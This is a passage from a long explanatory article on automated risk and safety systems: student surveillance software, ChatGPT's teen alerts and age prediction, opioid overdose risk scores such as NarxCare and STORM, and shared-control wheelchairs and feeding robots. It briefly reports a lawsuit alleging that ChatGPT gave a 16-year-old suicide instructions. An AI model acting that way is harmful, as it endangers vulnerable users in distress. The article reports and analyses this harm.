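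In Lawrence, one school board member defended the monitoring software by saying, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good." According to the Knight Institute, student journalists persuaded the high school to exempt their files from Gaggle, arguing that it would discourage critical reporting on the district. Nine current and former pupils then sued the district in 2025 over what they called unconstitutional surveillance. The district stopped using Gaggle that autumn, switched to a rival, ManagedMethods, and asked the court to dismiss the case. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that changing products didn't end the dispute, according to Signegy's blog post *Kansas School Swapped AI Surveillance Tools to Escape a Lawsuit* (2026).

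### Chatbots and teenagers in distress

Teenagers also confide in general chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him instructions for suicide. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) mentions seven lawsuits that year over psychological harm from ChatGPT. OpenAI responded with parental controls and said that ChatGPT would no longer discuss suicide with teenagers.

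ChatGPT's parental controls, which arrived in September 2025, let parents link their account to their child's. Jackson (2025), in *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, reports that software flags worrying conversations and sends them to trained staff. If the staff see signs of acute distress, they may notify the parents, unless the parents have opted out. The human check should prevent many false alarms, but it also means strangers read what a teenager wrote in confidence.

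OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also said it "may be very reasonable" to call the authorities when a young person is seriously discussing suicide and the company can't reach the parents, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. He had not yet decided which authorities to call, how to protect privacy, or what threshold would trigger the call. The threshold matters a great deal, given what has sometimes happened after schools passed alerts to the police.

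These protections depend on knowing who is a child. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a model that estimates whether a user is under 18. It considers how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, and any age they have given, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*. If the model is unsure, OpenAI treats the user as a minor and lets adults verify their age. This places part of the burden on adults. For example, a widow who wants to talk about her husband's suicide may first have to prove her age.

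Companies added more alerts in 2026. In July, OpenAI said it would notify parents with linked accounts if their child broke its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). That month, Meta announced alerts for parents whose teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with its chatbot (Constantin, 2026, *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*). On August 18, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections for users aged 13 to 17. Child safety experts said the company should first prove it could be trusted (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*).

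The campaign group Common Sense Media ran the first independent test for its Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, using more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. The system sent two alerts across 450 of the prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings and defends its process for linking accounts.

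If the test is representative, ChatGPT's alerts have the opposite fault from Gaggle's and miss teenagers in danger. A parent who has linked the accounts may take a lack of alerts to mean that their child is safe. Lowering the threshold would catch more teenagers in danger but also send more parents alerts about song lyrics and homework.

The test can't show what happens after a real alert, because the testers weren't real teenagers with real parents. A parent might respond by listening or by taking away the teenager's phone. Some teenagers, such as those hiding their sexuality from their family, may be distressed partly because of their parents. To learn whether alerts help, OpenAI and Meta would have to question teenagers and parents separately some weeks later. They would also need to find out how many teenagers had stopped confiding in the chatbot or moved to one that doesn't tell parents,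 because otherwise a fall in conversations about suicide could look like a success.

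## Overdose risk scores and the refusal of pain treatment

Opioid painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone relieve severe pain, but they are addictive and an overdose can stop a person's breathing. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* puts American overdose deaths in 2021 at 106,699, most of them involving an opioid. By then the main cause was illegally made fentanyl. Doctors control only prescriptions, and most states give them data or software to help decide who should get one. If the software suggests a high risk, the simplest way to protect the patient from an overdose is to withhold the drug, which may leave their pain untreated.

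### Prescription databases and NarxCare

Whenever an American pharmacy dispenses an opioid, it reports the sale to a prescription drug monitoring programme, a database run by the state. States built these databases to catch "doctor shopping", in which a patient collects prescriptions from several doctors who don't know about each other. Clinicians and pharmacists searched them 61.5 million times in 2014 and 1.4 billion times in 2023, according to *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025).

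Many of them see the records through NarxCare, a platform made by Bamboo Health, formerly Appriss Health. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* says that more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use it. NarxCare is a clinical decision support tool that displays two kinds of score, each ranging from 000 to 999.

Narx Scores summarize how much of a drug someone has received, with separate scores for opioids, sedatives and stimulants. For opioids, the software adds up doses, prescribers, pharmacies and overlapping prescriptions over periods of up to two years. It converts each total to a value between 0 and 99 by comparing the patient with others in the state's database, then takes a weighted average. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) gives the example of a patient with average values of 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for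 opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlaps. The weights are 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2, which gives (77 + 61 + 252 + 0 + 114)/8, or 63. The score's last digit is the number of active prescriptions. This patient has two, so the score is 632.

The score doesn't use machine learning, and it measures exposure, not misuse. A person who takes a large dose exactly as prescribed, from one doctor and one pharmacy, gets a mid-range score by design. Someone who takes only sedatives gets an opioid score above zero, because Bamboo Health wants to remind doctors that combining sedatives and opioids is dangerous. A score of 000 can mean that the patient has taken nothing or, according to Bamboo Health, that data are missing.

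Bamboo Health's Overdose Risk Score comes from a simple learned model, a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into an estimated probability. The company fitted it to data on more than 5,000 people in a Midwestern state who died of accidental overdoses between 2013 and 2016, and about 500,000 patients who did not. The 2023 version has nine inputs, all from the prescription database. The total opioid dose over the past year counts most, at about 25% to 30%. The model leaves out mental illness, lung disease and earlier overdoses, although all of them affect the risk. The dose includes buprenorphine, a standard treatment for opioid addiction, so a patient who starts taking it may get a higher score even though the drug lowers the risk of dying.

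Many clinics display Narx Scores next to the patient's vital signs, and Bamboo Health encourages clinicians to look at the scores early in the visit. A doctor may therefore see the score before hearing about the patient's pain, and the Toronto oximeter trial suggests that a displayed number can strongly sway a decision. Patients can request their prescription records from the state but can't open NarxCare. Bamboo Health says it gives its clients the model's inputs and weights. Its 2023 overview ranks the nine inputs but gives weights only for the first and the last three, and it omits the full formula. A newer version of the model has separate documentation.

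### How well the score identifies people who die

Bamboo Health also tested the Overdose Risk Score in a second state, with data from 2017 to 2023 on about 400 people who died of overdoses and 32,000 who didn't. The odds in the table are relative to the lowest band.

| Overdose Risk Score | Odds of overdose death, first state | Odds of overdose death, second state | Deaths in second state |
|---|---|---|---|
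| 000–199 | 1 | 1 | 210 |
| 200–299 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 90 |
| 300–399 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 45 |
| 400–499 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 20 |
| 500–599 | 12.4 | 4.4 | 22 |
| 600–999 | 19.3 to 29.3 | 4.4 | 13 |

More than half of those who died in the second state were in the lowest score band. If you pick one person who died and one who didn't, the person who died has the higher score about 68% of the time in the first state and 58% in the second, counting a tie within a band as half. Guessing would give 50%. Bamboo Health plausibly attributes the decline to illegal opioids, which don't appear in pharmacy records and had become a much larger cause of death. It adds that the second sample was small and that the newer version of the model performs better.

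The overview also reports a precision of 75% in the first state, but this figure is correct only if half the people in the sample died. Precision normally means the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The model flagged 57% of the people who died and 19% of those who didn't, so with equal numbers in each group, precision is 57/(57 + 19) = 0.75. If 1% died, as in the full training data, precision would be about 3%. A doctor reading the 75% figure could easily conclude that three out of four flagged patients will die of an overdose. In the second state, the model flagged 63% of those who died and 59% of the others, which is hardly better than flagging people at random.

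Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the model from its published description, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. Their best versions reached a precision of only 1% to 32%. The gap seems to come from how uncommon their outcomes were, although they suggested that undisclosed inputs or data processing might explain it. Those outcomes, which were addiction treatment and opioid-related diagnoses instead of death, occurred in about 1% of patients in one dataset and 11% in the other. At those rates, Bamboo Health's own figures for the first state would give a precision of 3% and 27%. The reconstruction therefore shows how misleading the 75% figure is, but not that the company is hiding a better model.

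Bamboo Health has promoted a peer-reviewed 2021 study as validating NarxCare for screening patients, but validating a screening tool does not show that it helps patients.

### How dose thresholds became limits

In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline for primary care doctors who treat chronic pain. It gave doses in morphine milligram equivalents, which convert each opioid into the amount of morphine with a similar effect. It advised doctors to reassess a patient carefully before raising the dose to 50 a day, and to either avoid raising it to 90 or justify doing so. The advice was voluntary and did not require doctors to cut the dose of a patient who was already above 90.

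Lawmakers, insurers and pharmacies nevertheless turned the guideline into fixed limits. *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model* describes blanket restrictions on the dose and supply for new patients, followed by growing concern about untreated pain. Fixed limits are easier to enforce, because an insurer's computer can reject any prescription above 90 but can't determine whether a doctor has justified it.

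In its 2022 revision, CDC removed the 50 and 90 thresholds from the recommendations, though it still describes 50 in the supporting text as a point beyond which extra benefit tends to shrink relative to risk. CDC told organizations not to treat the guideline as an inflexible standard and advised against stopping opioids abruptly unless there are signs of a life-threatening problem.

Revising a guideline doesn't repeal the laws and insurance rules based on it. *Pain patients caught in the crossfire of US opioid policies, experts say* (Olinger, 2026) reports that doctors and advocates still blame government rules for leaving some people with chronic pain without relief. The FDA changed its labelling requirements for opioids in 2025, and *New FDA opioid labeling keep focus on individualized care* (Lubell, 2025) reports that the American Medical Association approved of the new requirements' emphasis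 on individual decisions.

### Patients whom doctors turned away

Maia Szalavitz reported the best-known case involving NarxCare in *Wired* in 2021. A Michigan woman had endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. Her doctor's office sent her a letter that dropped her as a patient and cited a NarxCare report. She came to suspect that medicines vets had prescribed for her dogs under her name had raised her score.

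Beverly Schechtman of the Doctor Patient Forum, a group for people with pain, told Axios (*FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device*, 2023) that doctors keep turning away patients in acute pain or on long-term opioids. Her group naturally hears from people who had bad experiences. Nobody knows how often a risk score causes a doctor to refuse a prescription, because doctors seldom record the score as the reason.

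Some patients get high scores because of how they receive care. Kate Nicholson of the National Pain Advocacy Center says in *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* that a group practice can look like several prescribers, and that people with complex illnesses often see several specialists. Bamboo Health's overview gives a similar example of a hypothetical patient with 17 prescribers in a year. He may attend a clinic with many doctors, or lack a regular doctor and rely on emergency departments.

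A score could be biased even if it doesn't include race. Bamboo Health says that race, ethnicity, insurance and method of payment are not inputs, but the number of prescribers may partly reflect poverty or poor access to care. A direct test would compare overdose rates among people of different races who have the same score. Wang and colleagues argue that outsiders can't systematically assess the score's fairness while key elements remain proprietary, so the evidence of bias is mostly indirect.

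*Automated opioid risk scores* uses NarxCare as an example of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people by giving their knowledge too little credit. A doctor may trust the score over a patient who says she takes her pills as prescribed, and she can't inspect the formula to dispute the result. The law of consent gives her little help, because it lets adults with decision-making capacity refuse a bed alarm or a tracker but doesn't let them require a doctor to prescribe.

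### The maker's reply and the petitions to the FDA

Bamboo Health repeatedly warns in its documents that NarxCare should not be the "sole justification" for giving or refusing medication. The company leaves the decision to the clinician and tells patients who feel they were wrongly refused medication to speak to their doctor, or to contact the state's database administrator or medical board. Appriss Health's *About NarxCare*, a leaflet on the website of Florida's health department, goes further and says that clinicians should always discuss concerns with the patient before changing treatment.

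This is good advice, but warning doctors not to rely on the score alone rules out very little, because a nervous doctor can nearly always find a second reason to refuse. Bobby Mukkamala of the American Medical Association says in *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* that many people give the score much more weight than they should. The Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit, told Axios that doctors fear being prosecuted as over-prescribers if they give opioids to someone with a high score. Their fear is like that of the nurse with a bed alarm, except that a doctor can lose a licence or go to prison.

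The company has also changed how it describes the score. Appriss Health (2019) advertised "Predictive Risk Scores" that would calculate a patient's risk of overdose and addiction, and listed criminal justice data among the possible inputs. Bamboo Health now says that NarxCare has never contained criminal histories and that the Overdose Risk Score "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose. If the score does not predict this, it is hard to see why pharmacists should be shown it.

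The distinction may matter legally because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Bamboo Health says NarxCare qualifies because it makes no clinical recommendations. But the exemption also requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for the score independently, and Wang and colleagues reply that clinicians may be unable to do so. They add that FDA guidance classifies software that produces a risk score for a condition as a device.

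In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and take it off the market. Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that the agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds that July, because such petitions can't be used to demand enforcement. Inside Health Policy reported that the FDA nevertheless promised to investigate. The Doctor Patient Forum filed a second petition in spring 2025, asking for a formal review, clear rules for risk-scoring software and disclosure of the algorithms. It drew more than 1,000 comments within a few months, but the FDA doesn't appear to have answered it.

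### What happened after doctors cut the dose

Refusing or reducing opioids would be easier to defend if it prevented overdoses. Alicia Agnoli and colleagues published the most widely cited study of dose reduction in *JAMA* in 2021. They used insurance records of more than 113,000 patients who had taken a stable dose of at least 50 morphine milligram equivalents a day for a year, and compared periods after a dose reduction, or taper, with periods without one.

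| Events per 100 patients per year | No taper | After a taper |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose or withdrawal | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| Mental health crisis | 3.3 | 7.6 |

Physician's Weekly reports that, after adjustment, the combined rate of overdose and withdrawal was 1.68 times as high after a taper (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 1.85). Faster tapers had worse results. Part of the increase may be withdrawal caused by the taper itself, and the figures include only events that brought someone to a hospital or emergency department.

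But doctors don't choose at random whom to taper. Suppose a doctor cuts a patient's dose because the patient is drinking heavily and running out of pills early. If the patient overdoses a month later, the drinking may be the cause, but the overdose still raises the study's estimate of the risk of tapering. Insurance records rarely show what worried the doctor, so no adjustment can fully remove this confounding.

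A follow-up by researchers at the same university compared the same patients before and after an opioid taper. HMP Global Learning Network's *Opioid Tapering Linked With Increased Risk for Overdose, Mental Health Crises* reports that both overdoses and mental health crises were more common in the second year after the taper than before it. Stable differences between patients can't explain this increase, and its timing shows that it isn't only due to short-lived withdrawal. The study can't rule out that patients were already getting worse when their doctors began the taper.

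Adrienne Sabety and colleagues found a better comparison, described in Stanford Health Policy's *What Happens When Patients Lose Their Long-Term Opioid Treatment?* They compared 48,079 Medicare patients on long-term opioids whose prescriber had stopped seeing patients, for example by retiring or dying, with the same number whose prescriber had not. A doctor's retirement doesn't depend on whether a particular patient is misusing pills. Patients who lost their opioids this way had more suicide attempts and other mental health crises for several months, but no significant change in overdoses or deaths. Losing a doctor also disrupts other care, which could explain some of the crises.

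Sabety concluded that stopping opioids is "far less harmful than previously thought", and her method guards against confounding better than Agnoli's. But neither study found a benefit that would justify imposing the burden on patients. The Hospitalist quoted researchers from a later tapering study who thought harm was rare but still found no support in the data for dose thresholds or mandatory tapers. Some patients may still do better on a lower dose, particularly if they want to cut down and can do so slowly.

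Many don't get that chance. *Factors Associated With Abrupt Discontinuation of Long-Term High-Dose Opioid Treatment* (Vivas-Valencia, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which more than 70% of such treatments ended abruptly. The databases are probably not the main cause, since most treatments already ended abruptly and policies to increase database use did not make this substantially more common.

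### A lower recorded dose and more deaths

The prescription database records what pharmacies dispense. If a patient's prescription is stopped and the patient starts buying pills on the street, the recorded dose falls to zero and the risk scores decline as the old prescriptions age. But the patient is in far more danger, because street pills may contain fentanyl in unknown amounts. People who stop taking opioids for a while also lose their tolerance, so a dose they once took safely can kill them.

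Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 patients on high doses of opioids each have a 0.5% chance of a fatal overdose in a year, so about five would be expected to die. Their doctors then stop prescribing. 850 of the patients take no more opioids, and their risk falls to 0.2%. The other 150 turn to illegal pills, and their risk rises to 3%. Expected deaths rise to 6.2 (1.7 + 4.5). In this example, stopping the prescriptions increases expected deaths if more than about 11% of patients turn to illegal pills. Whether deaths rose or fell, the database would show no opioid prescriptions for any of the 1,000 patients, which would look like complete success.

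The national figures show the same divergence, though not its cause. *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* reports that opioid prescriptions have fallen by nearly half since 2012, while overdose deaths from all drugs rose from 8.2 per 100,000 people in 2002 to 32.6 in 2022. Fentanyl would probably have spread even if doctors had kept prescribing as before, and deaths have since begun to fall. But the amount prescribed was no longer a good guide to the number of deaths.

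A risk score can become a target in the same way. A Cleveland Clinic article for doctors is titled *Optimize patients for surgery by reducing their overdose risk score*. Careful prescribing before surgery is sensible, but a doctor can also lower the score by withholding pills from a patient who needs them.

### STORM and the team review

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, built its own model, the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM). STORM uses a patient's full medical record, including mental illness, addiction, earlier overdoses and emergency visits, to estimate the chance of an overdose or suicide-related event in the next year. According to AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, STORM identified nearly twice as many of the patients who later had such an event as earlier methods did.

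STORM's dashboard lists the reasons for a patient's risk and steps that might reduce it, such as supplying naloxone (a drug that reverses an overdose), writing a suicide safety plan or treating addiction. In 2018 the VHA ordered its medical centres to review every patient in the top 1% of estimated risk, using a team with expertise in the patient's main problems. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* explains how the VHA then extended this duty to the top 5%, with randomly chosen centres starting six months before the others.

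The randomized evaluation covered all 140 medical centres and 44,042 patients whose STORM risk scores fell between the top 1% and the top 5%. Every patient had a score throughout, and only the requirement to review them changed. Teams reviewed 29.8% of patients when review was required and 4.2% when it wasn't. Over about four months, 12.2% of patients in both groups had a serious event, such as an overdose, a suicide attempt or a fall. After adjustment, the odds of dying from any cause were 22% lower when review was required, with a confidence interval from 6% to 35%.

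That result is impressive but calls for caution. The researchers added deaths as an outcome after the trial had begun. Before adjustment, slightly more patients died under the mandate (6.9%) than without it (6.7%). A trial of this design has to adjust for calendar time, because the mandated periods come later, but the benefit appears only after the adjustments.

The effect is also surprisingly large for the number of reviews. A 22% reduction in the odds means about 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients, but the mandate added only about 26 reviews per 100 patients. About 1.7 of those 26 patients would normally have died in the period, so reviews alone would have had to prevent about four in five of those deaths. Perhaps teams reviewed the sickest patients first, or the "very high" label on the dashboard led other staff to act. The true effect may also be smaller than the estimate.

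*Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality* (Li, Barr and colleagues, 2023) examined the 10,685 trial patients on long-term opioid treatment. Among them, the mandate lowered the share who died by 3.3 percentage points and the share who stopped opioids by 11 points, so it did not work by taking opioids away from these patients. A doctor deciding alone may feel safest stopping the prescription after seeing an alarming score, but may have the confidence to continue it once a team has reviewed the whole case and recorded its reasons.

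Another group, veterans with newly diagnosed opioid addiction, did worse. Rastegar's *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids* summarizes an analysis of 28,251 of them. About 1.4% died within 90 days, and the odds of death were 1.7 times as high under the mandate. Among those who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it, the odds were 5.9 times as high. Rastegar suggests that doctors may have stopped the drugs too quickly, and that clinics may have lacked the resources to treat so many new patients.

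The 5.9 figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 19, and the researchers chose that comparison afterwards. Reviews may also have changed who was diagnosed with addiction, making the two groups less comparable. Even so, both secondary analyses fit the idea that patients were safer if they stayed in treatment. They also show that a supportive-sounding team review isn't necessarily harmless.

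### The score or the response?

The STORM trial tested a response to a risk score. It can't show that the model chose the right patients, because no group of centres reviewed patients chosen another way. NarxCare has no comparable trial and no set response to a high score, so one pharmacist may offer naloxone because of it while another may refuse a prescription.

By the threshold formula, an intervention is worthwhile when the risk of a serious overdose is above c/(rL), where c is the intervention's burden, r is the share of serious overdoses it prevents, and L is the loss from one. Suppose that loss is 100. If offering naloxone and a short conversation has a burden of 0.05 and prevents one serious overdose in ten, it is worthwhile above a risk of 0.5%, so even a crude risk score is good enough. Stopping a prescription and leaving someone in severe pain has a burden of 10. Even if it prevented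 half of all serious overdoses, it would be worthwhile only above a risk of 20%, and if it prevented none, it would not be worthwhile at any risk.

Whether a risk score helps or harms patients depends on the response it triggers, and its accuracy mostly affects how much. Accuracy matters more when the response is helpful but scarce. Extending STORM reviews to the top 5% strained staff at many centres, and a model that selected the wrong patients for review would waste staff time that others needed. When the response is harmful, a more accurate score could even make things worse by directing that response at the people least able to withstand it.

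*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial that will randomize primary care practices. The trial will test overdose risk predictions together with prompts to clinicians in the medical record, as a clinic would use them.

The VHA was also better placed than most users of NarxCare to learn what happened to patients after it changed their prescriptions, because it usually remains responsible for them and its records include deaths. A pharmacist who turns a stranger away because of a high score will rarely learn whether that person found another pharmacy, went home in pain or bought pills on the street.

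## Wheelchairs and feeding robots that share control with their users

Care homes sometimes refuse residents a powered wheelchair because somebody might get hurt. A person too weak to push a manual chair can often still move a joystick, but driving also takes memory, attention and judgement. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) reports that about 65% of older people in Canadian institutions have a cognitive impairment. It also reports that many institutions ban powered wheelchairs entirely, while others test each driver. Residents who fail the test have to wait for someone to push them.

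*Mechatronic Anti-Collision System for Electric Wheelchairs Based on 2D LiDAR Laser Scan* points out that an older person hit by a wheelchair may break a hip and die of the complications. Because the victim may be someone else, the driver can't simply accept the risk the way a patient can when refusing a bed alarm. But denying a resident a powered wheelchair also places a heavy burden on them. Viswanathan, Little and colleagues, in *Intelligent Wheelchairs for Cognitively-Impaired Older Adults in Long-Term Care*, link the loss of independent mobility to isolation and depression. Care homes have little evidence to help them weigh this harm against the risk of collisions. Dickson, Gohil and Unsworth (2023), in *Powered mobility device use in residential aged care*, found very little research even on how to help residents drive safely.

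An intelligent wheelchair might allow a care home to let residents drive powered chairs more often. Its sensors detect obstacles, and its software can stop or steer the chair before it hits them.

### A chair that stops too soon

How and colleagues fitted an ordinary powered wheelchair with a camera that measures distance. If anything comes within 70 cm of the camera, or about 40 cm of the footrests, the chair stops and the joystick can't move it in that direction. If the driver is still stuck two seconds later, a recorded voice suggests a way round, such as "try turning left". The distance limits are fixed, and the system doesn't learn. The chair stopped in all 100 test runs toward walls, walkers, canes and people.

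The stopping distance is the chair's intervention threshold. An engineer judged only on collisions would make it as long as possible, since a chair that barely moves has few collisions. But a diner who stops 40 cm short of the table can't reach the plate. Doorways are even harder, because a chair 65 cm wide has only 12.5 cm to spare on each side of a 90 cm doorway. A rule that stopped the chair within 30 cm of any obstacle would never let it through.

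How and colleagues left tables and doorways for later work. Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016) tested a chair that stopped 30 cm from obstacles in *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*. They had to add an exception for parking, which let the driver approach a table at a very slow "docking" speed after the chair had stopped. This worked because the researchers knew where the driver was going. A chair on its own would need either input from someone or a way to detect whether the object ahead is a lunch table or somebody's walking frame.

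### How a person and a machine steer together

In *shared control*, a person and a machine both contribute to each movement or decision. The simplest version is a weighted average:

executed command = (1 − a) × user's command + a × machine's command.

The weight a runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the machine does.

Suppose the 65 cm chair is 2 m from the 90 cm doorway and facing its centre. The driver pushes the joystick 10 degrees to the right, which would take the chair into the door frame. The machine commands 0 degrees, straight ahead. If a is 0.2, the chair heads 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8 degrees to the right, reaches the wall 28 cm off centre and hits the frame. If a is 0.8, it heads 2 degrees to the right, arrives 7 cm off centre and gets through with about 5 cm to spare. With these commands, any a above about 0.64 gets the chair through.

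But she may have wanted to read the noticeboard to the right of the door. Her joystick command would be the same, and at a = 0.8 the chair would carry her into the next room. The right value of a therefore depends on how well the machine predicts her goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) compares a version of blending that gives no help until the machine's confidence in its prediction passes a threshold with a method that helps from the start, before the goal is clear.

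Averaging can also turn two good commands into a bad one. If a pillar stands straight ahead, the driver may steer 20 degrees left while the machine steers 20 degrees right. Either command would avoid the pillar, but at a = 0.5 they cancel and the chair drives into it.

Other designs avoid constant blending. The table shows what each would do if the driver headed for the door frame.

| Method | What the chair does | Burden on the driver |
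|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Halts near the frame and blocks that direction | Loses speed and has to find the gap alone |
| Steering correction | Turns away from the frame at the last moment and keeps moving | Briefly loses control of direction |
| Blending at a = 0.8 | Turns toward the middle of the doorway all the way | Has little control of direction throughout |
| Prompting | Plays a message such as "try turning left" | Has to listen, understand and react |

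In the formula, stopping means the machine commands zero speed and *a* jumps from 0 to 1 at a set distance. With steering correction, *a* jumps to 1 for direction only. With prompting alone, *a* stays at 0.

Some chairs adjust how much control they give the driver. Viswanathan and colleagues describe a system by Urdiales and colleagues that gives the driver's steering more weight when it is safe, smooth and direct. In tests, it largely evened out the driving of 30 hospital patients with very different abilities. How and colleagues summarize a later evaluation of the same team's chair with 18 people aged 36 to 84. Some couldn't finish a household course when the chair only prevented collisions, but everyone finished it with shared control. Drivers with high cognitive ability gained less, perhaps because they resisted the chair's corrections.

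### Residents who tried the chairs

In *Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Viswanathan, Little and colleagues tested a wheelchair that stopped before obstacles and gave spoken directions. It used a probabilistic model of the driver's awareness to determine when to speak. In 2011, six care home residents with mild to moderate cognitive impairment, or close to it, drove the chair through a maze of foam boards eight times with its help and eight times without.

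| Resident's age | Collisions per run without help | Collisions per run with help | Distance without help | Distance with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 18.2 m | 11.3 m |
| 71 | 1.1 | 0 | 11.3 m | 11.3 m |
| 66 | 0.1 | 0 | 13.9 m | 11.3 m |
| 86 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.7 m | 11.3 m |
| 91 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 18.9 m | 11.9 m |
| 80 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 11.3 m | 11.3 m |

Everyone had fewer collisions with help, but two women accounted for about 85% of the unassisted collisions. The 66-year-old man hit something once in eight unassisted runs, so the chair had almost no collisions to prevent. He complained during one trial that "it's not going where I'm telling it to go". He and the 91-year-old woman needed directions, because they forgot the route. A single setting for all six would have either stopped good drivers who were lost or given directions to people who knew the way but kept hitting the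 walls.

Stopping made the course take longer for three of the six residents. The chair's top speed was 0.25 metres a second, perhaps a quarter of walking pace, and two residents wanted to go faster. When the researchers asked about a chair that would drive itself, the 91-year-old replied, "I want to be in control!" The two residents with the clearest memory problems most wanted to stay in control, while three less confused residents were willing to let a reliable chair drive. The sample is tiny, but it is a reason not to assume that confused people want to decide less.

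Prompting can leave the driver less in charge than it seems to. In their review of these studies, Viswanathan and colleagues report that the two residents who were confident of the route ignored more than 93% of the chair's wrong directions. The other four followed between 25% and 60% of them, so the people who most need directions are also the least able to reject wrong ones.

The evaluation by How and colleagues was smaller still, with five residents enrolled and only two finishing. With the system, both had fewer collisions and found driving less demanding, and one increased the share of right turns made without a collision from 10% to 100%. Neither finished the course faster. One followed only 76.5% of the correct spoken prompts, and the other only 56.4%. Both had driven without the system first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

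The 2016 study by Viswanathan and colleagues is the most informative about what drivers want. The ten residents who took part, aged 62 to 98, had mild to moderate cognitive impairment, and five had already been refused a powered wheelchair. A researcher walking nearby stood in for the AI, overriding the joystick with a game controller when necessary, so the team could compare designs without building them. Each resident drove 45 times across three modes, doing tasks such as entering a lift and parking at a table. The chair stopped near obstacles in one mode, steered around them in another, and drove itself in the third.

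After each task the residents ranked the modes. They preferred steering to stopping in 28 of 50 rankings and stopping to steering in 9. They also preferred steering to automatic driving, by 26 to 17. In the other rankings they had no clear preference. The 50 rankings came from only ten people, so they are weaker evidence than 50 separate opinions, but they fit the complaints about stopping in the earlier study. One resident said of the stopping mode that "it takes hours to get in here".

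When the chair drove itself toward a table, some residents waved their hands, shouted "stop!" or reached out to tap it, even though the chair was moving very slowly. Automatic parking might have saved time at meals, but it frightened people who didn't yet trust the chair to stop before their knees reached the table.

The same person could want different amounts of help on different days. A man with Parkinson's disease said he had no choice but to use the automatic mode when his symptoms were bad, but he wanted to drive himself at other times. A woman who kept falling asleep in automatic mode worried that she would "forget how to drive". Another woman, who was often disoriented and had failed an ordinary driving assessment, wanted the chair to go where she told it "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it hurt nobody. Her rule treats danger to others differently from danger to herself.

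The study had no unassisted mode because the researchers thought one would be unsafe for these drivers. Homes had turned down five of them, who would otherwise have had no powered chair, so even one that stopped too often would give them more freedom. The most experienced driver already used a powered chair, so the study's chair could only restrict him. He said the system "made no difference" and that he wouldn't use it.

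None of these results shows that an intelligent chair improves a resident's life over months. How and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which six residents with mild dementia trained on a chair with a bumper that stopped it on contact. One became more mobile and felt better, another disliked how slow and bulky the chair was, and several weren't suited to longer-term use. A woman in the 2016 study wanted to drive uphill across the building to see her friend. Visits like that would be worth counting alongside collisions.

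### Who controls the fork

Feeding robots raise the question of who should be in control, while posing little danger to bystanders. A typical robot uses an arm to pick up food and bring it to the mouth of someone who can't use their own arms. Many users have full decision-making capacity, so nobody can justify taking control from them by saying they don't understand the choice.

An early system succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts to feed eight people with motor impairments, according to *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019). The one failure happened when a participant accidentally pressed the stop button. Participants rated their sense of independence at 4.5 out of 5 with the robot and 3.25 with their usual way of eating.

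In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues asked how much of the work users wanted such a robot to take over. Ten people aged 28 to 57, most of them with spinal cord injuries, ate pieces of fruit from a fork held by a robot arm. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose the angle at which the fork picked up the fruit, the moment it approached and the angle at which it entered the mouth. In each of three other versions, the robot made one of these choices. In some trials, the researchers made the robot fail on purpose, for instance by missing the fruit and trying again. Eight more people with impairments watched the trials on video and rated them.

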